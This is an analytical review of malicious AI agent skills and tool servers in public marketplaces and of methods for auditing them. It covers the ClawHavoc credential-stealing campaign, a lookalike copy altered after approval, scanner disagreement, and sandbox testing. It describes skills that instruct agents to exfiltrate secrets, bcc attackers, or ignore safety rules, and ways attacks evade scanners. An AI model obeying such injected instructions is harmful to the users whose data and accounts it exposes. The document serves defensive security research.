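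A flag from an automatic scanner is even weaker evidence of malice. For *AI Agent Skills*, the security vendor Safety scanned 88 leading entries on skills.sh, flagged 28 and confirmed none as malicious. For flyingpenguin's *ToxicSkills Revisit*, a blogger ran a pattern search over 68,321 ClawHub skills. The search marked one in eight as a critical risk, but the blogger judged 95% of those flags harmless. By that one person's judgement, about 0.6% of the skills had a serious problem. Different scanners also flag different skills, so the percentage flagged depends partly on which scanner is used.

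### ClawHavoc

ClawHavoc is Koi's name for the campaign behind the 335 skills. The skills imitated things people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names closely resembled "ClawHub". Their pages told the user to install an extra program before using the skill, and that program was malware. On Apple computers it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals passwords, browser data, private files and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

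What failed was admission to the marketplace. According to Snyk, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, with no security review.

Several teams noticed the wave at the same time. OpenSourceMalware dates the first 28 malicious skills to 27–29 January 2026 and a second group of 386 to 31 January–2 February. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), dated 4 February, gives more than 230. Bitdefender, a security vendor, found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, another vendor. OpenSourceMalware and Koi both trace their finds to the same attacker's server, so the lists must overlap heavily, and adding the numbers together would count many skills more than once.

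On 16 February, Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824, by which time ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The count had more than doubled in a fortnight, but the malicious share had fallen from 11.9% to at most 7.7% because other uploads had grown faster.

Koi reported its findings to ClawHub and gave it the full list of skills to remove. On 5 February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that eight of their 76 malicious skills were still available to install. Four of the eight have names that are also on Koi's list. Two of the other four are borderline. The researchers count them as confirmed malicious but note that they take "no malicious action per se". These two skills insert odd hidden characters into the agent's messages and try to persuade it to ignore its safety rules.

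Koi's six finds outside the main campaign included a weather tool that read the file where the user's OpenClaw agent keeps its credentials and sent the contents to an outside address. This resembles the hypothetical case of the developer and her forecast.

The ClawHavoc reports establish what the skills were built to do and that they stayed up long enough for outsiders to find them. They don't establish how many people lost anything. Koi's report also promotes a Koi product, a free skill that checks others against the company's database, and ends by inviting readers to contact the company. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the more dramatic descriptions, but not to doubt the count of 341 skills, since Koi published the name of every one.

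### How the real attacks compare with the laboratory ones

Most of the malicious skills found so far are ordinary malware distributed as skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 of them from ClawHub, and 607 (86.3%) used the same lure as ClawHavoc, a fake requirement to install something first. This lure can fool a person as easily as an agent. Malicious installers were also a leading type in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), accounting for 34 of 82 skills that hid an attack behind a harmless purpose.

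Attacks that depend on manipulating the model seem to be a minority. Liu, Chen and colleagues sorted their 157 skills by technique and found 110 that download and run outside code but don't try to override the agent's instructions. Only 16 try to override the instructions without downloading and running outside code, and 8 do both. One of the skills that manipulated the agent was an email tool with instructions to add the attacker as a hidden recipient on messages without asking permission or mentioning it.

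Snyk found prompt injection in 91% of its 76 confirmed cases, which seems to contradict this, but its definition covers any hidden or deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose. The sample scan in its announcement applies the label to a disguised installation command like those in ClawHavoc. By that definition, most ordinary malware on ClawHub would also count as prompt injection.

The disguised attacks that did so well in *SkillJect* are therefore not the main kind found in marketplaces. Attackers may not have needed them, since crude attacks were getting through. Disguised attacks may also be present but undetected, because each count began with patterns the researchers already knew to look for, and a skill that matched none of them never reached a reviewer. *MalSkillBench* describes its real samples as a record of a few large campaigns, so it adds artificial ones to cover the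 remaining types of attack.

Research demonstrations may also have added to the totals. One of the 157 skills is a near-copy of a legitimate skill for editing presentations. Three added lines upload the user's files under the pretence of making a backup. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko built a nearly identical skill for a demonstration in October 2025. The two sites index whatever they find on GitHub, so this entry could be the demonstration skill or a copy of it.

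### Clean copies that turned harmful

The best-documented case of change after approval took place on skills.sh in July 2026. The security vendor Zenity Labs reported it in August in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*.

On 2 July an attacker copied the entire public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a lookalike name. By 5 July the skills in the copy had begun to gather installs on skills.sh, though they were still identical to the real ones. On 11 July the attacker altered the accompanying setup guide so that an agent following it would run a program that collected cloud keys, database passwords and similar secrets, searching more than a hundred locations for them. The skills stayed up for three weeks and appeared on the site's trending list on 11 July and again later in the month. Vercel and GitHub took them down within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

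The failure was that a listing kept its reputation after its contents changed. Nothing was wrong with the skills on 5 July, so an inspection that day would not have found a problem.

Popularity was no protection either, as the Paperclip copies were eighth on the trending list on the day they turned harmful. In February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had found no critical problems in the hundred most used skills on skills.sh, which they considered consistent with community use filtering out bad ones. They also warned users not to rely on popularity, because publishers can inflate download figures.

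The same attacker also tried PyPI and did much worse there. Others spotted one malicious package in under two hours and a second within an hour, although both projects still recorded some downloads until 26 July. Outside researchers and automated scanners watch new packages on PyPI. The lack of such watchers on skills.sh probably explains much of the gap between three weeks there and two hours on PyPI, though a single attacker's experience can't prove it.

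### Why installs are not victims

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family of Paperclip copies. Zenity says it doesn't know the number of victims, and The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* included that caveat. TechRadar reported the 1.7 million downloads under the headline *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

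Based on Zenity's own data, the total appears to count many installations several times. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later in the campaign, individual skills had install counts near 300,000, and six times that is close to the final total. The most likely explanation is that people installed all six skills at once and the site counted each one. If so, the 1.7 million installs would come from somewhat fewer than 300,000 installations.

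Even 300,000 would be a count of installs rather than people. The site counts a person with several machines more than once, and does the same for an automated system that sets itself up again for every job. Some of the installs may not have come from real users. One of the copies had 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker created the account, which is surprisingly fast for an unknown publisher.

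Nor does an install mean that harm followed. Users who installed before 11 July received clean files and would have been at risk only if they later updated. An agent would use the altered guide when it needed to install or start Paperclip itself, and many users may never have asked for that. The malware also needed to find credentials worth stealing. Zenity recommends treating a machine as compromised if the malware ran on it, and investigating any install where there is no evidence that it ran.

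There may be few direct victims, but each compromise could do serious harm. One developer's cloud key can expose the data of all of a company's customers, even though none of them installed anything. Zenity also warns that copies of the instructions may survive in other repositories and on users' machines, where no counter records them.

### Tool servers

Far less is known about tool servers in public marketplaces than about skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an early study that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. The server figures here include no set of cases confirmed by running them, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did for 157 skills. Their study left out servers because servers work differently from skills. Remote servers are even harder to survey because outsiders can't read their code.

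The most frequently mentioned case is postmark-mcp, a server that copied emails in September 2025, as Errico and colleagues describe. The failure was that no one checked how the server used its legitimate permission to send email. The case shows that this kind of theft happens outside the laboratory, but a single case can't show how common it is.

### Tests of marketplace review

Counts and incidents show what got past a marketplace's checks, but not how much the checks stopped. Of the 400 malicious skills in *MalSkills*, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that claim to run security checks. ClawHub has its own moderation engine and uses the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, while skills.sh uses tools from three security companies, including Snyk. *MalSkills* concludes that such scanning is not yet sufficient, and the 262 misses support that. But nobody can work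 out how often the checks fail without knowing how many malicious skills the same registries blocked.

Planting a component avoids part of this difficulty, because the tester already knows the right verdict. In *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), researchers uploaded a malicious tool server to three platforms, and one of them labelled it safe. This was worse than having no check, because the label gave users a reason to trust the server. The result shows that a "safe" label can be wrong, but a single planted server can't measure how often a platform makes this mistake.

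*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a larger test that the security firm AIR ran in June 2026. AIR published a skill in a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. The skill passed every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA. It sent agents to an outside web page, which AIR changed after the scans. The new content was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address. The scans failed because they assessed the skill's files, while its behaviour depended on a page that the scanners did not control.

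AIR, which had a commercial interest in a striking result, says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. If that number counts agents that sent back an address, it is better evidence than an install counter, because each of those agents would have followed the changed instructions. If it counts downloads, it has the same weaknesses as the 1.7 million figure. The finding about the scanners doesn't depend on how many agents the skill reached.

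One remedy for such changes is pinning, which fixes a component to one approved version so that later changes don't reach the user. Pinning wouldn't have helped with AIR's skill, because its files stayed the same. It could have protected people who had pinned the Paperclip copies before 11 July, but only if their software verified that it had installed the version they chose. That verification was missing in Plugin4Shell, a case from September 2026, so users who pinned a version could still receive a different one.

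## Audits that read a component without running it

The scanners that passed AIR's skill read its files without running them, a method called static analysis. It is quick and cannot harm the auditor's machine. It also covers code that might never run in a short test, such as the dormant triggers that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in most of the candidates they rechecked. But it misses anything that reaches the agent from outside those files, as AIR's test showed.

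### Rules and model judges

A rule-based scanner searches a component for patterns that the scanner's makers wrote in advance. A pattern may be a piece of text, such as the usual location of a user's cloud keys. It may also describe the structure of code, so the scanner parses a script and looks for, say, a command that the script assembles while it runs. Antivirus engines compare files with records of known malware. VirusTotal, which ClawHub uses, collects the results of about seventy such engines.

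One rule might match the weather tool because its script opens a credentials file, and another because it sends data to the internet. Both would also match a legitimate weather tool, which has to send its own access key to a forecast service. A narrower rule for cloud keys would distinguish the two tools, but it would also flag every legitimate tool for managing cloud accounts, because rules like these don't take a component's purpose into account.

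An auditor can give a language model a component's description, instructions and scripts, and ask whether the component is malicious. The model may flag, for example, a forecasting tool that requests cloud keys it doesn't need. However, whoever wrote the component also wrote the text the model reads, and that text can include a prompt injection aimed at the model.

### Comparing what a skill declares with what it can do

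A more structured audit works out what a component can do and compares that with its description. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, do this for skills. They work at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Their method describes every skill with a fixed vocabulary of 29 capabilities, such as reading a file or making a network request, and proceeds in four steps:

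1. It lists the declared capabilities, D. A parser reads the structured fields of the skill's metadata and a language model reads the prose, quoting the words that support each entry.
2. It lists the actual capabilities, A. Code analysers read the scripts and a language model reads the instructions. In Python scripts, the analyser also traces where data comes from and where it goes.
3. It compares the lists. A \ D is the set of capabilities that the skill has but doesn't declare, and D \ A is the set that it declares but lacks.
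4. A language model receives this evidence together with the skill's text and labels the skill safe or malicious. If the evidence includes a high-risk combination, the method labels the skill malicious whatever the model answered.

The override in step 4 mattered for one real skill that the model had labelled safe. The skill contained a hidden program that would have given an outsider control of the machine.

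Suppose the weather tool is a skill that is described as only fetching forecasts from an online service. Then D = {network request}. Its script contacts the service, but also reads the cloud keys and sends them away, so A = {network request, file read, credential access}. The difference, A \ D, is {file read, credential access}, and the trace shows data flowing from a credential to the network, so an auditor would have good reason to block the skill.

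Now suppose the thief writes a fuller description, saying that the tool reads an access key from a settings file and sends it to the forecast service. All three capabilities are now in D, so A \ D is empty. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't record the destination, so the flow from a credential to the network also looks the same as in an honest tool. Only the model in step 4 could still notice that the script reads the wrong key. A thief can therefore get past the comparison of lists by declaring broad capabilities and giving a plausible reason for them.

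Wu and colleagues applied the method to 49,943 skills from ClawHub in early 2026 and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. Including mismatches that their software could not sort into groups, and counting skills with the same name separately, raises the share to 91.0%. A marketplace can't treat a mismatch as a sign of attack when four in five skills have one. The team therefore used rules and a language model to sort the mismatches by probable cause, and attributed 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to malicious intent. Their human checks did not cover these intent labels, so the split is only an estimate.

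The type of mismatch may be more useful than the total. The classifier attributed 10% of undeclared file operations to malice, compared with 56% of undeclared credential access and 96% of undeclared attempts to control the agent. One skill in the last group was described as a messaging integration, but its metadata contained instructions for the agent to use it for every question and to pass each exchange through a background script.

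Wu and colleagues assembled 404 malicious and 502 harmless skills to test detection. They compared their method with part of a rule-based scanner from Cisco and with a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, that only read each skill. Their own method used the same model to give its verdicts.

| Method | Share of 44 real malicious skills caught | Share of all 404 malicious skills caught | False-positive rate |
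|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based scanner | 39% | 35% | 18.1% |
| Language model alone | 32% | 69% | 0.6% |
| Behavioural integrity verification | 64% | 93% | 2.2% |

The extra evidence clearly helped the model. But the method's headline score, an F1 of 0.949 (an average of the share of attacks caught and the share of flags that were right), depends mostly on 360 artificial attacks, which the team generated with the published methods of *Skill-Inject* and *SkillJect*. It missed 16 of the 44 real malicious skills, which came from the 157 that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed.

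The test set also contained a far larger share of malware than a marketplace does. Of the skills the method flagged in the test, 97% were malicious. At the 0.27% malicious share that *MalSkills* found, a registry of 50,000 skills would contain 135 malicious ones. At the rates above for real malware and harmless skills, the method would catch about 86 of them and flag about 1,100 harmless skills, so only one flag in fourteen would be right. A marketplace could have people review 1,200 flagged skills, but it could not reasonably block them all automatically.

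### Descriptions and code in tool servers

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for tool servers written in Python. The software collects each tool's description and the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, along with any functions that function calls, up to three levels down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the description with the code.

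Their illustration is a weather tool. Its description mentions only weather queries, but its code also saves each city the user asks about, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may want this for recommendations, but neither the user nor the agent is told about it. Among the real servers, they found a tool that was described as a local weather forecast, but its code looked up exchange rates.

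The model's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. On 400 manually checked pairs of descriptions and code, it found 47% of the mismatches when asked whether the two were consistent, and all of them when asked whether they were inconsistent. However, 21% of its flags were wrong with the second question, compared with 4% with the first. Shi and colleagues therefore ask both questions and have the model reconsider when its answers conflict. This found 97% of the mismatches, with 4% of flags wrong.

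The 97% is probably too high for servers in general because of how the team chose the 400 pairs. They took 200 that the method had marked inconsistent and 200 that it had marked consistent. Five of the 200 "consistent" pairs (2.5%) were mismatches. In the full data the method marked 15,123 pairs as consistent, so at the same rate it would have missed about 380 mismatches while correctly finding about 1,830. It would therefore have found about 83% of mismatches, although this estimate is rough because it is based on only five errors.

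The full dataset covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. The method marked 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of all tools, or 11.2% of those with a description and code it could compare. Thirty-five percent of servers had at least one inconsistent tool.

Few of these mismatches are necessarily attacks. In the largest group, 35.4%, the description promised features the code lacked. Another 24.8% were undeclared side effects, which include heavy resource use and changes to settings as well as sending data to outsiders. Because 183 servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools, a registry could correct most of them by contacting relatively few publishers.

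A tool's description can also match its code and still leave the user exposed, because it doesn't specify which files the tool may touch. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's server for the version-control system Git. One tool added files to a project's record, as described, but it also accepted files from outside the project's folder, so a manipulated agent could use it to expose the user's credentials. A later release fixed the flaw.

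Huang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and managed to start and classify 4,806. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could work with files although their main purpose was something else, such as storing an agent's memories. The researchers treat this as a reason to look closer rather than a violation, since a memory server has to save its data somewhere. A language model assigned the categories, and nobody has measured how accurate they are.

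Reading the source code produced more specific warnings. Huang and colleagues' software examined 4,292 servers and flagged 2,818 for possible faults in how they check file locations. The researchers then confirmed 150 cases by running selected tools in a sandbox. A case counted only if the tool reached beyond the files it should have needed. The software inferred which files a tool needed from its description, launch settings and code, partly with a language model, and the researchers did not measure how often the inference was right. They suggest adding a field to the protocol in which each tool would declare the files it needs. Auditors could then check tools against a stated limit, and hosts could enforce it.

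### A badge for accurate descriptions

In *Cross-Layer Misalignment Detection in Agent Skills* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a skill is aligned if its instructions and other files support what its metadata claims. The paper suggests that marketplaces could award a "verified-alignment badge" to skills that pass a comparison of this kind.

They trained small language models to make this judgement, first on the text of public skills and then on real skills paired with their own descriptions, descriptions taken from other skills, or deliberately altered descriptions. The models learned to score the genuine pairs higher. They were tested on 1,444 real skills that human annotators had checked, of which 1,150 were aligned and 294 misaligned.

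Before this training, none of the five models tested found more than 24 of the 294 misaligned skills. The best trained model found 203, with no false alarms, when its prompt included two worked examples. Without the examples, it found only 133. If the model with examples had awarded a badge to every skill it passed, 91 of the 1,241 badges (7.3%) would have gone to misaligned skills.

Even a deserved badge would have shown little about safety. The annotators rated each skill's safety separately from its alignment:

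| | Safe | Suspicious | Malicious | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 685 | 252 | 213 | 18.5% |
| Misaligned | 196 | 38 | 60 | 20.4% |

The two shares are almost the same. A perfect test of alignment would have given the badge to 213 malicious skills, because a skill counts as aligned if its description accurately discloses the harmful behaviour. Malicious skills are far rarer in a marketplace than in this test set, which Zhang and colleagues drew from skills a scanner had already flagged. But a user who saw the badge could easily take "verified" to mean "safe". The team recommends its method as a first filter and expects marketplaces to keep manual audits and sandbox tests.

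### Three scanners on the same skills

A marketplace could run several scanners so that each might catch what the others miss. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May 2026. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

| Scanner | What it mainly examines | Skills flagged |
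|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, compared with known malware and suspect addresses | 5,225 (7.75%) |
| Pattern rules | Suspicious text and code | 4,434 (6.57%) |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | 32,856 (48.71%) |

Together, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but all three agreed on only 468, or 0.69% of all the skills scanned. A single scanner was responsible for 81.9% of the flagged skills. Any two scanners agreed on at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

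The 10.4% overlap between the pattern rules and SkillSpector makes their disagreement look larger than it is. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the pattern rules flagged. Even if it had flagged all of them, the overlap would have been at most 13.5%, because it flagged so many other skills. The results from VirusTotal and the pattern rules are better evidence of disagreement, because the two flagged similar numbers of skills. Their overlap could have reached 85% but was only 6.5%.

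Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what each scanner reads. VirusTotal can detect a known password stealer but not whether a skill requests more authority than its job requires. A SkillSpector flag often means that a skill could cause serious damage if misused, a risk that a user may reasonably accept. For example, one skill with the maximum SkillSpector score openly syncs the user's meeting notes to local files, and ClawHub labelled it clean.

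The dataset can't show which scanner is right because its labels are not ground truth. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them after reading the scanners' own results and information about the publisher. Scoring the scanners against these labels would be partly circular. Koc and colleagues call the labels a "silver standard" and plan a set of human labels for disputed cases.

The labels also mix different kinds of harm. ClawHub labelled 206 skills malicious, but at least one, which openly offered to help agents get past websites' bot checks, posed no obvious threat to the person installing it. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 and SkillSpector flagged 14, while 50 had no flag from any scanner. The researchers attribute SkillSpector's low count to malware in bundled code that it doesn't examine. SkillSpector flags almost half of all skills, so missing this malware could explain a rate near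 that average, but not one of 6.8%. It may have returned no usable result for many of the 206.

Attackers can also hide what a skill does from all of these methods. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that disguised skills passed most install-time scanners in a university test.

### A signed report from competing auditors

*The Skill Ceiling* (Phan, 2026) proposes a more ambitious audit for tool servers. Ivan Phan wrote the paper with help from Claude, used ChatGPT and Gemini as critical reviewers, and self-published it in March 2026. Phan acknowledges that nobody has tested the design, invites security researchers to attack it, and has only low to moderate confidence that such audits could work reliably at scale.

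Phan's starting point is that registries have begun to verify who published a server, while hardly anyone verifies what it does. The audit would work as follows:

1. The publisher gives the auditors access to the server's source code in an isolated environment, so the code can stay secret from everyone else.
2. Several AI models from competing companies read the code independently. Each reports what the server does, which outside services it contacts, where data goes and whether this matches the tool descriptions.
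3. A consortium of AI companies signs the resulting report.
4. The server presents its list of tools and the signed report whenever a host connects. The host checks the signature against a list of auditors it trusts, much as a browser checks a website's certificate.

The signed report would be a behavioural certificate. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a more modest certificate for skills, in which a signer attests that a skill's effects stay within a list of declared capabilities. The host still asks a person to approve any irreversible action outside that list, so the user keeps some protection if the signer was wrong. The scheme's highest level requires a machine-checkable proof, which was only an aspiration when the paper appeared. A companion paper, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), sets out to supply methods for such proofs.

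Phan's certificate has a basic weakness, because the auditors read source code but the user connects to a running server. The weather tool's publisher could submit harmless code, receive a certificate and then run a different program at the same address. The signature would reveal a change to the tool descriptions, which the consortium signed, but it would remain valid if only the code behind them changed.

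For a local server, the host could compare a digital fingerprint of the files it downloaded with that of the audited version. This would work if the fingerprint also covered any outside packages the program loads. For a remote server, the host would need proof of what another company's computer is running. The consortium could host the server, or the publisher could use special hardware that reports which program is running, but Phan's design includes neither. The certificate is therefore weakest for closed, remote servers, where users cannot inspect the code themselves.

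The host would also check the certificate without contacting the auditors. This avoids a delay, but the check would not reveal whether the auditors had discovered a theft and withdrawn their approval.

Phan expects models from different companies to have different blind spots, so a server built to fool one might not fool another. How much it helps to use several models depends on how often they miss the same harmful servers. Suppose each of three auditors misses 10% of harmful servers. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss a given harmful server is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

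Now suppose that half of each auditor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. They all miss the 5% of harmful servers in that blind spot. Each also misses another 5% independently, from the remaining 95%. The probability that all three miss a harmful server is then

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%, which is fifty times the independent figure.

Extra auditors also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 2% of harmless servers, and any one flag blocks a server, three independent auditors block 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9% of harmless servers. The figure would be lower if they tended to flag the same harmless servers, but no lower than 2%. Phan doesn't specify what should happen when the auditors disagree. The table adds a rule that requires two flags to block a server, using the same hypothetical rates.

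| What blocks a server | Harmful servers missed, independent errors | Harmful servers missed, half of misses shared | Harmless servers blocked, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag from a single auditor working alone | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| A flag from any of three auditors | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Flags from at least two of three auditors | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.1% |

If auditors' errors are independent, blocking a server when any one auditor flags it has a clear advantage over requiring two flags. But if the auditors miss many of the same harmful servers, the one-flag rule catches few additional harmful servers and blocks many more harmless ones.

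None of these studies measured how often leading models from different companies miss the same harmful component. Phan cites a study by Mason in which several models read the standing instructions of coding agents and found kinds of problem that a single model had missed. This supports using different models, although those problems were conflicts between instructions, not attempts to deceive an auditor. However, all the auditors in Phan's scheme would read the same source code, so they would all miss harm that comes from a web page the server fetches later. They might also share a weakness if the consortium gave them all the same question, since the wording of the question greatly affected Shi and colleagues' results.

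The calculation also assumes that misses happen by chance. An attacker with access to the same three models could test a server in private and revise it until all of them passed it, much as the *SkillJect* program rewrote its attacks after each failure. Even auditors that usually miss quite different attacks could then all miss the same one.

Someone would also have to pay for the audits, and every release would need a new certificate. If 20,000 servers each published an update every month and three models audited each update at $5 per audit, the 720,000 audits a year would cost $3.6 million, which large AI companies could afford. Human review might be harder to provide. If nearly all the releases were harmless and a flag from any one model blocked a release, the models would wrongly block about 14,000 releases a year. At two hours per appeal, reviewing them would take 28,000 hours of expert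 work, or roughly 16 full-time jobs.

Phan expects the AI companies in the consortium to contribute the audit capacity, since they would all benefit from safer servers. But a company that contributed nothing would benefit too, and some members would be auditing their competitors' servers. Charging publishers would avoid the free-rider problem, but it would give auditors a reason to please the publishers paying them and could drive away hobbyists who publish useful servers for free.

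## Audits that run a component, and limits enforced while it works

An auditor can also run a component in an isolated environment and record what it does. Disguising the files is much less effective against this kind of test. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 622 real malicious skills to a popular scanner from Cisco, which flagged 98.6% of them. After the researchers rewrote the skills without changing their behaviour, the scanner flagged only 10.1%. The researchers' own tool, SkillDetonate, runs each skill. It caught 87.6% of the originals and 83.8% of the rewritten versions.

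### How a sandbox test works

Suppose the weather tool is a skill. SkillDetonate would test it in these steps:

1. It starts a container, separate from the auditor's own files, with an ordinary agent and the skill inside.
2. The agent uses the skill as a victim's agent would, for example to look up Thursday's forecast.
3. A layer in the container's file system answers every request to open a file. The skill's own files open normally. For a sensitive file, such as the one with the cloud keys, the layer returns a unique marker instead of the contents, so the test puts no real secret at risk.
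4. A monitor in the operating system records which programs start, which files they read and write, and what they send over the network.
5. SkillDetonate traces the markers. Once a program has read marked data, every file it writes afterwards also counts as marked, so compressing or encrypting the data doesn't hide where it came from. The agent sees only the marker too. If the marker appears in a command the agent writes, the data must have come from the sensitive file.
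6. SkillDetonate raises an alarm if marked data goes to an address the auditor has not approved. It also does so if the skill writes outside its permitted folders, or runs a program from an untrusted source.

The weather tool would fail this test when it sent the marked keys to its publisher. A harmless weather tool might also fail if its own access key was in a file the auditor treats as sensitive and the auditor had not approved the forecast service's address. So even a behavioural test depends on someone's list of what is allowed.

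Ji and colleagues measured what two parts of SkillDetonate's design contribute. Without marker tracing, the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, because harmless skills that opened sensitive files appeared to be stealing data. When a skill unpacks new instructions while it runs, SkillDetonate gives them to the same agent to follow. Without this step, the detection rate for self-unpacking skills fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

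### What the tests of skills caught

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that both reads a skill's files and runs the skill. It first works out from the skill's description what the skill needs to do. It then checks the files for behaviour that might go beyond this, and designs a test for each suspicion. For the weather tool, SkillSentry might plant fake cloud keys and request a forecast.

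SkillSentry runs each test four times: with and without the planted file, and with and without the skill in each case. It includes runs without the skill because an agent may open a file on its own. The tool reports a violation only if the harmful action was completed, happened only with the skill, can be traced to the skill's files, and wasn't needed for the skill's stated purpose. If it can't trigger the suspected behaviour, it records the test as unresolved rather than passed.

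| Tool | Test set | Harmful skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 450 harmful and 150 harmless cases, based on *SkillJect* | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| SkillDetonate | 622 real malicious skills, each in three forms | 87.3% | No harmless skills in the set |
| SkillSentry | SkillTrustBench | 96.1% | 4.2% |
| SkillSentry | MalSkillBench | 94.7% | 2.3% |
| SkillSentry | HarmfulSkillBench | 99.5% | No harmless skills in the set |

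SkillDetonate raised three false alarms in 150 cases (50 harmless skills in three forms each), a rate of 2.0%. With so few cases, the true rate could be below 1% or close to 6%.

The 87.3% comes from real skills in the *MalSkillBench* collection. Ji and colleagues left out 81 of the 703 skills because they could not reproduce the harm in a single Linux sandbox. Counting those as misses would lower SkillDetonate's detection rate on skills in their original form from 87.6% to about 78%. The Cisco scanner did better on the originals, probably because most use the ClawHavoc lure, which scanner makers already know, but running a skill works better than scanning it once an attacker has disguised it.

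In most of SkillDetonate's misses, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was no harm to observe. A more cautious test agent therefore catches fewer malicious skills, and a skill it ignored may still harm a user whose agent is more likely to follow instructions. Other missed skills did nothing because they needed a live server, an access key or an account that the sandbox lacked. A few ran past the 15-minute limit.

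SkillSentry's results show how much a test depends on knowing what to look for. When Li and colleagues had the tool run skills without first reading their files, it caught 8% of the harmful skills from SkillTrustBench and 4% of those from *MalSkillBench*. When it only read the files, it caught 80% and 84%. Nearly all the percentages for these reduced versions of the tool are multiples of four, which suggests samples of only a few dozen skills, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

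Running the skills mainly reduced false alarms. On SkillTrustBench, a language model that only read the skills caught slightly more of the harmful ones than SkillSentry did, but it flagged 49.5% of the harmless ones. On MalSkillBench, the same model caught 98.7% of harmful skills, flagged only 3.9% of harmless ones, and did slightly better overall than SkillSentry. The benefit of a sandbox therefore depends on how closely the harmless skills resemble the harmful ones.

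Some of the skills that SkillSentry labels malicious may only be careless. One skill's description said it would delete temporary files after the user confirmed, but its script deleted them without asking. SkillSentry planted files in the folder, detected that the script deleted them, and labelled the skill malicious. The test proved that the description was false, but it couldn't show whether the publisher meant harm.

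Both tools are slow but affordable. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds and 14,000 tokens per skill. On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry took 119 seconds and roughly 190,000 input tokens per skill.

### Tool servers are harder to run

Many tool servers won't start without an account, an access key or a particular set-up. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, selected 100 popular repositories, found 91 they could try to run, and got 35 to work. Of the other 56, 19 could not be built, 31 failed to start or connect, and 6 failed or timed out during calls. To test every server, a marketplace would probably have to require publishers to supply a working test set-up.

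Their test looks for a narrower kind of leak than SkillDetonate. It plants unique values in a server's settings, a file and the arguments of a call, then searches for those values in what the server returns to the model. This can reveal when a non-malicious server puts a secret into the model's context, from which a manipulated agent could pass it on.

On 30 small test programs, Tan and colleagues' tool caught 16 of 18 risky cases and flagged none of the 12 harmless ones. The two it missed were meant to contact an outside server without revealing anything in their output. The weather tool could do the same, returning a correct forecast while sending the keys over its own connection. An auditor would also have to monitor network connections to catch it.

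In a deeper test of the working servers, 33 ran again and 12 returned planted values. Tan and colleagues do not count these as confirmed vulnerabilities. One server had only repeated an invalid search term in an error message. For safety, the test skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest running commands, writing or deleting, so it does not examine the tools that could do the most damage.

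The network results show how much a short test can miss. Fourteen servers had descriptions that suggested network access, but the test never triggered any. Another four used the network even though their descriptions gave no reason to expect it. Tan and colleagues state that finding no leak doesn't prove there is none.

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the user's own agent test the server. Before real use, the agent sends the server mock calls that contain no user data, and a language model checks whether the replies fit the tool descriptions. Real calls then run inside a guard that limits which files and network addresses the server can reach. After a number of calls, the model compares the server's recent behaviour with what it did earlier.

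The researchers tested MCPShield on 76 malicious servers with six models. Agents resisted 10.05% of the attacks without the defence and 95.30% with it. Contrary to the abstract's claim that MCPShield avoids false positives, agents using it also refused some harmless servers, from 2.4% with GPT-4o-mini to 29.4% with Qwen3-235B. These percentages fit a test set of only about 17 harmless servers, so the rates are imprecise. Still, a user whose agent refused more than a quarter of harmless servers would probably switch the defence off.

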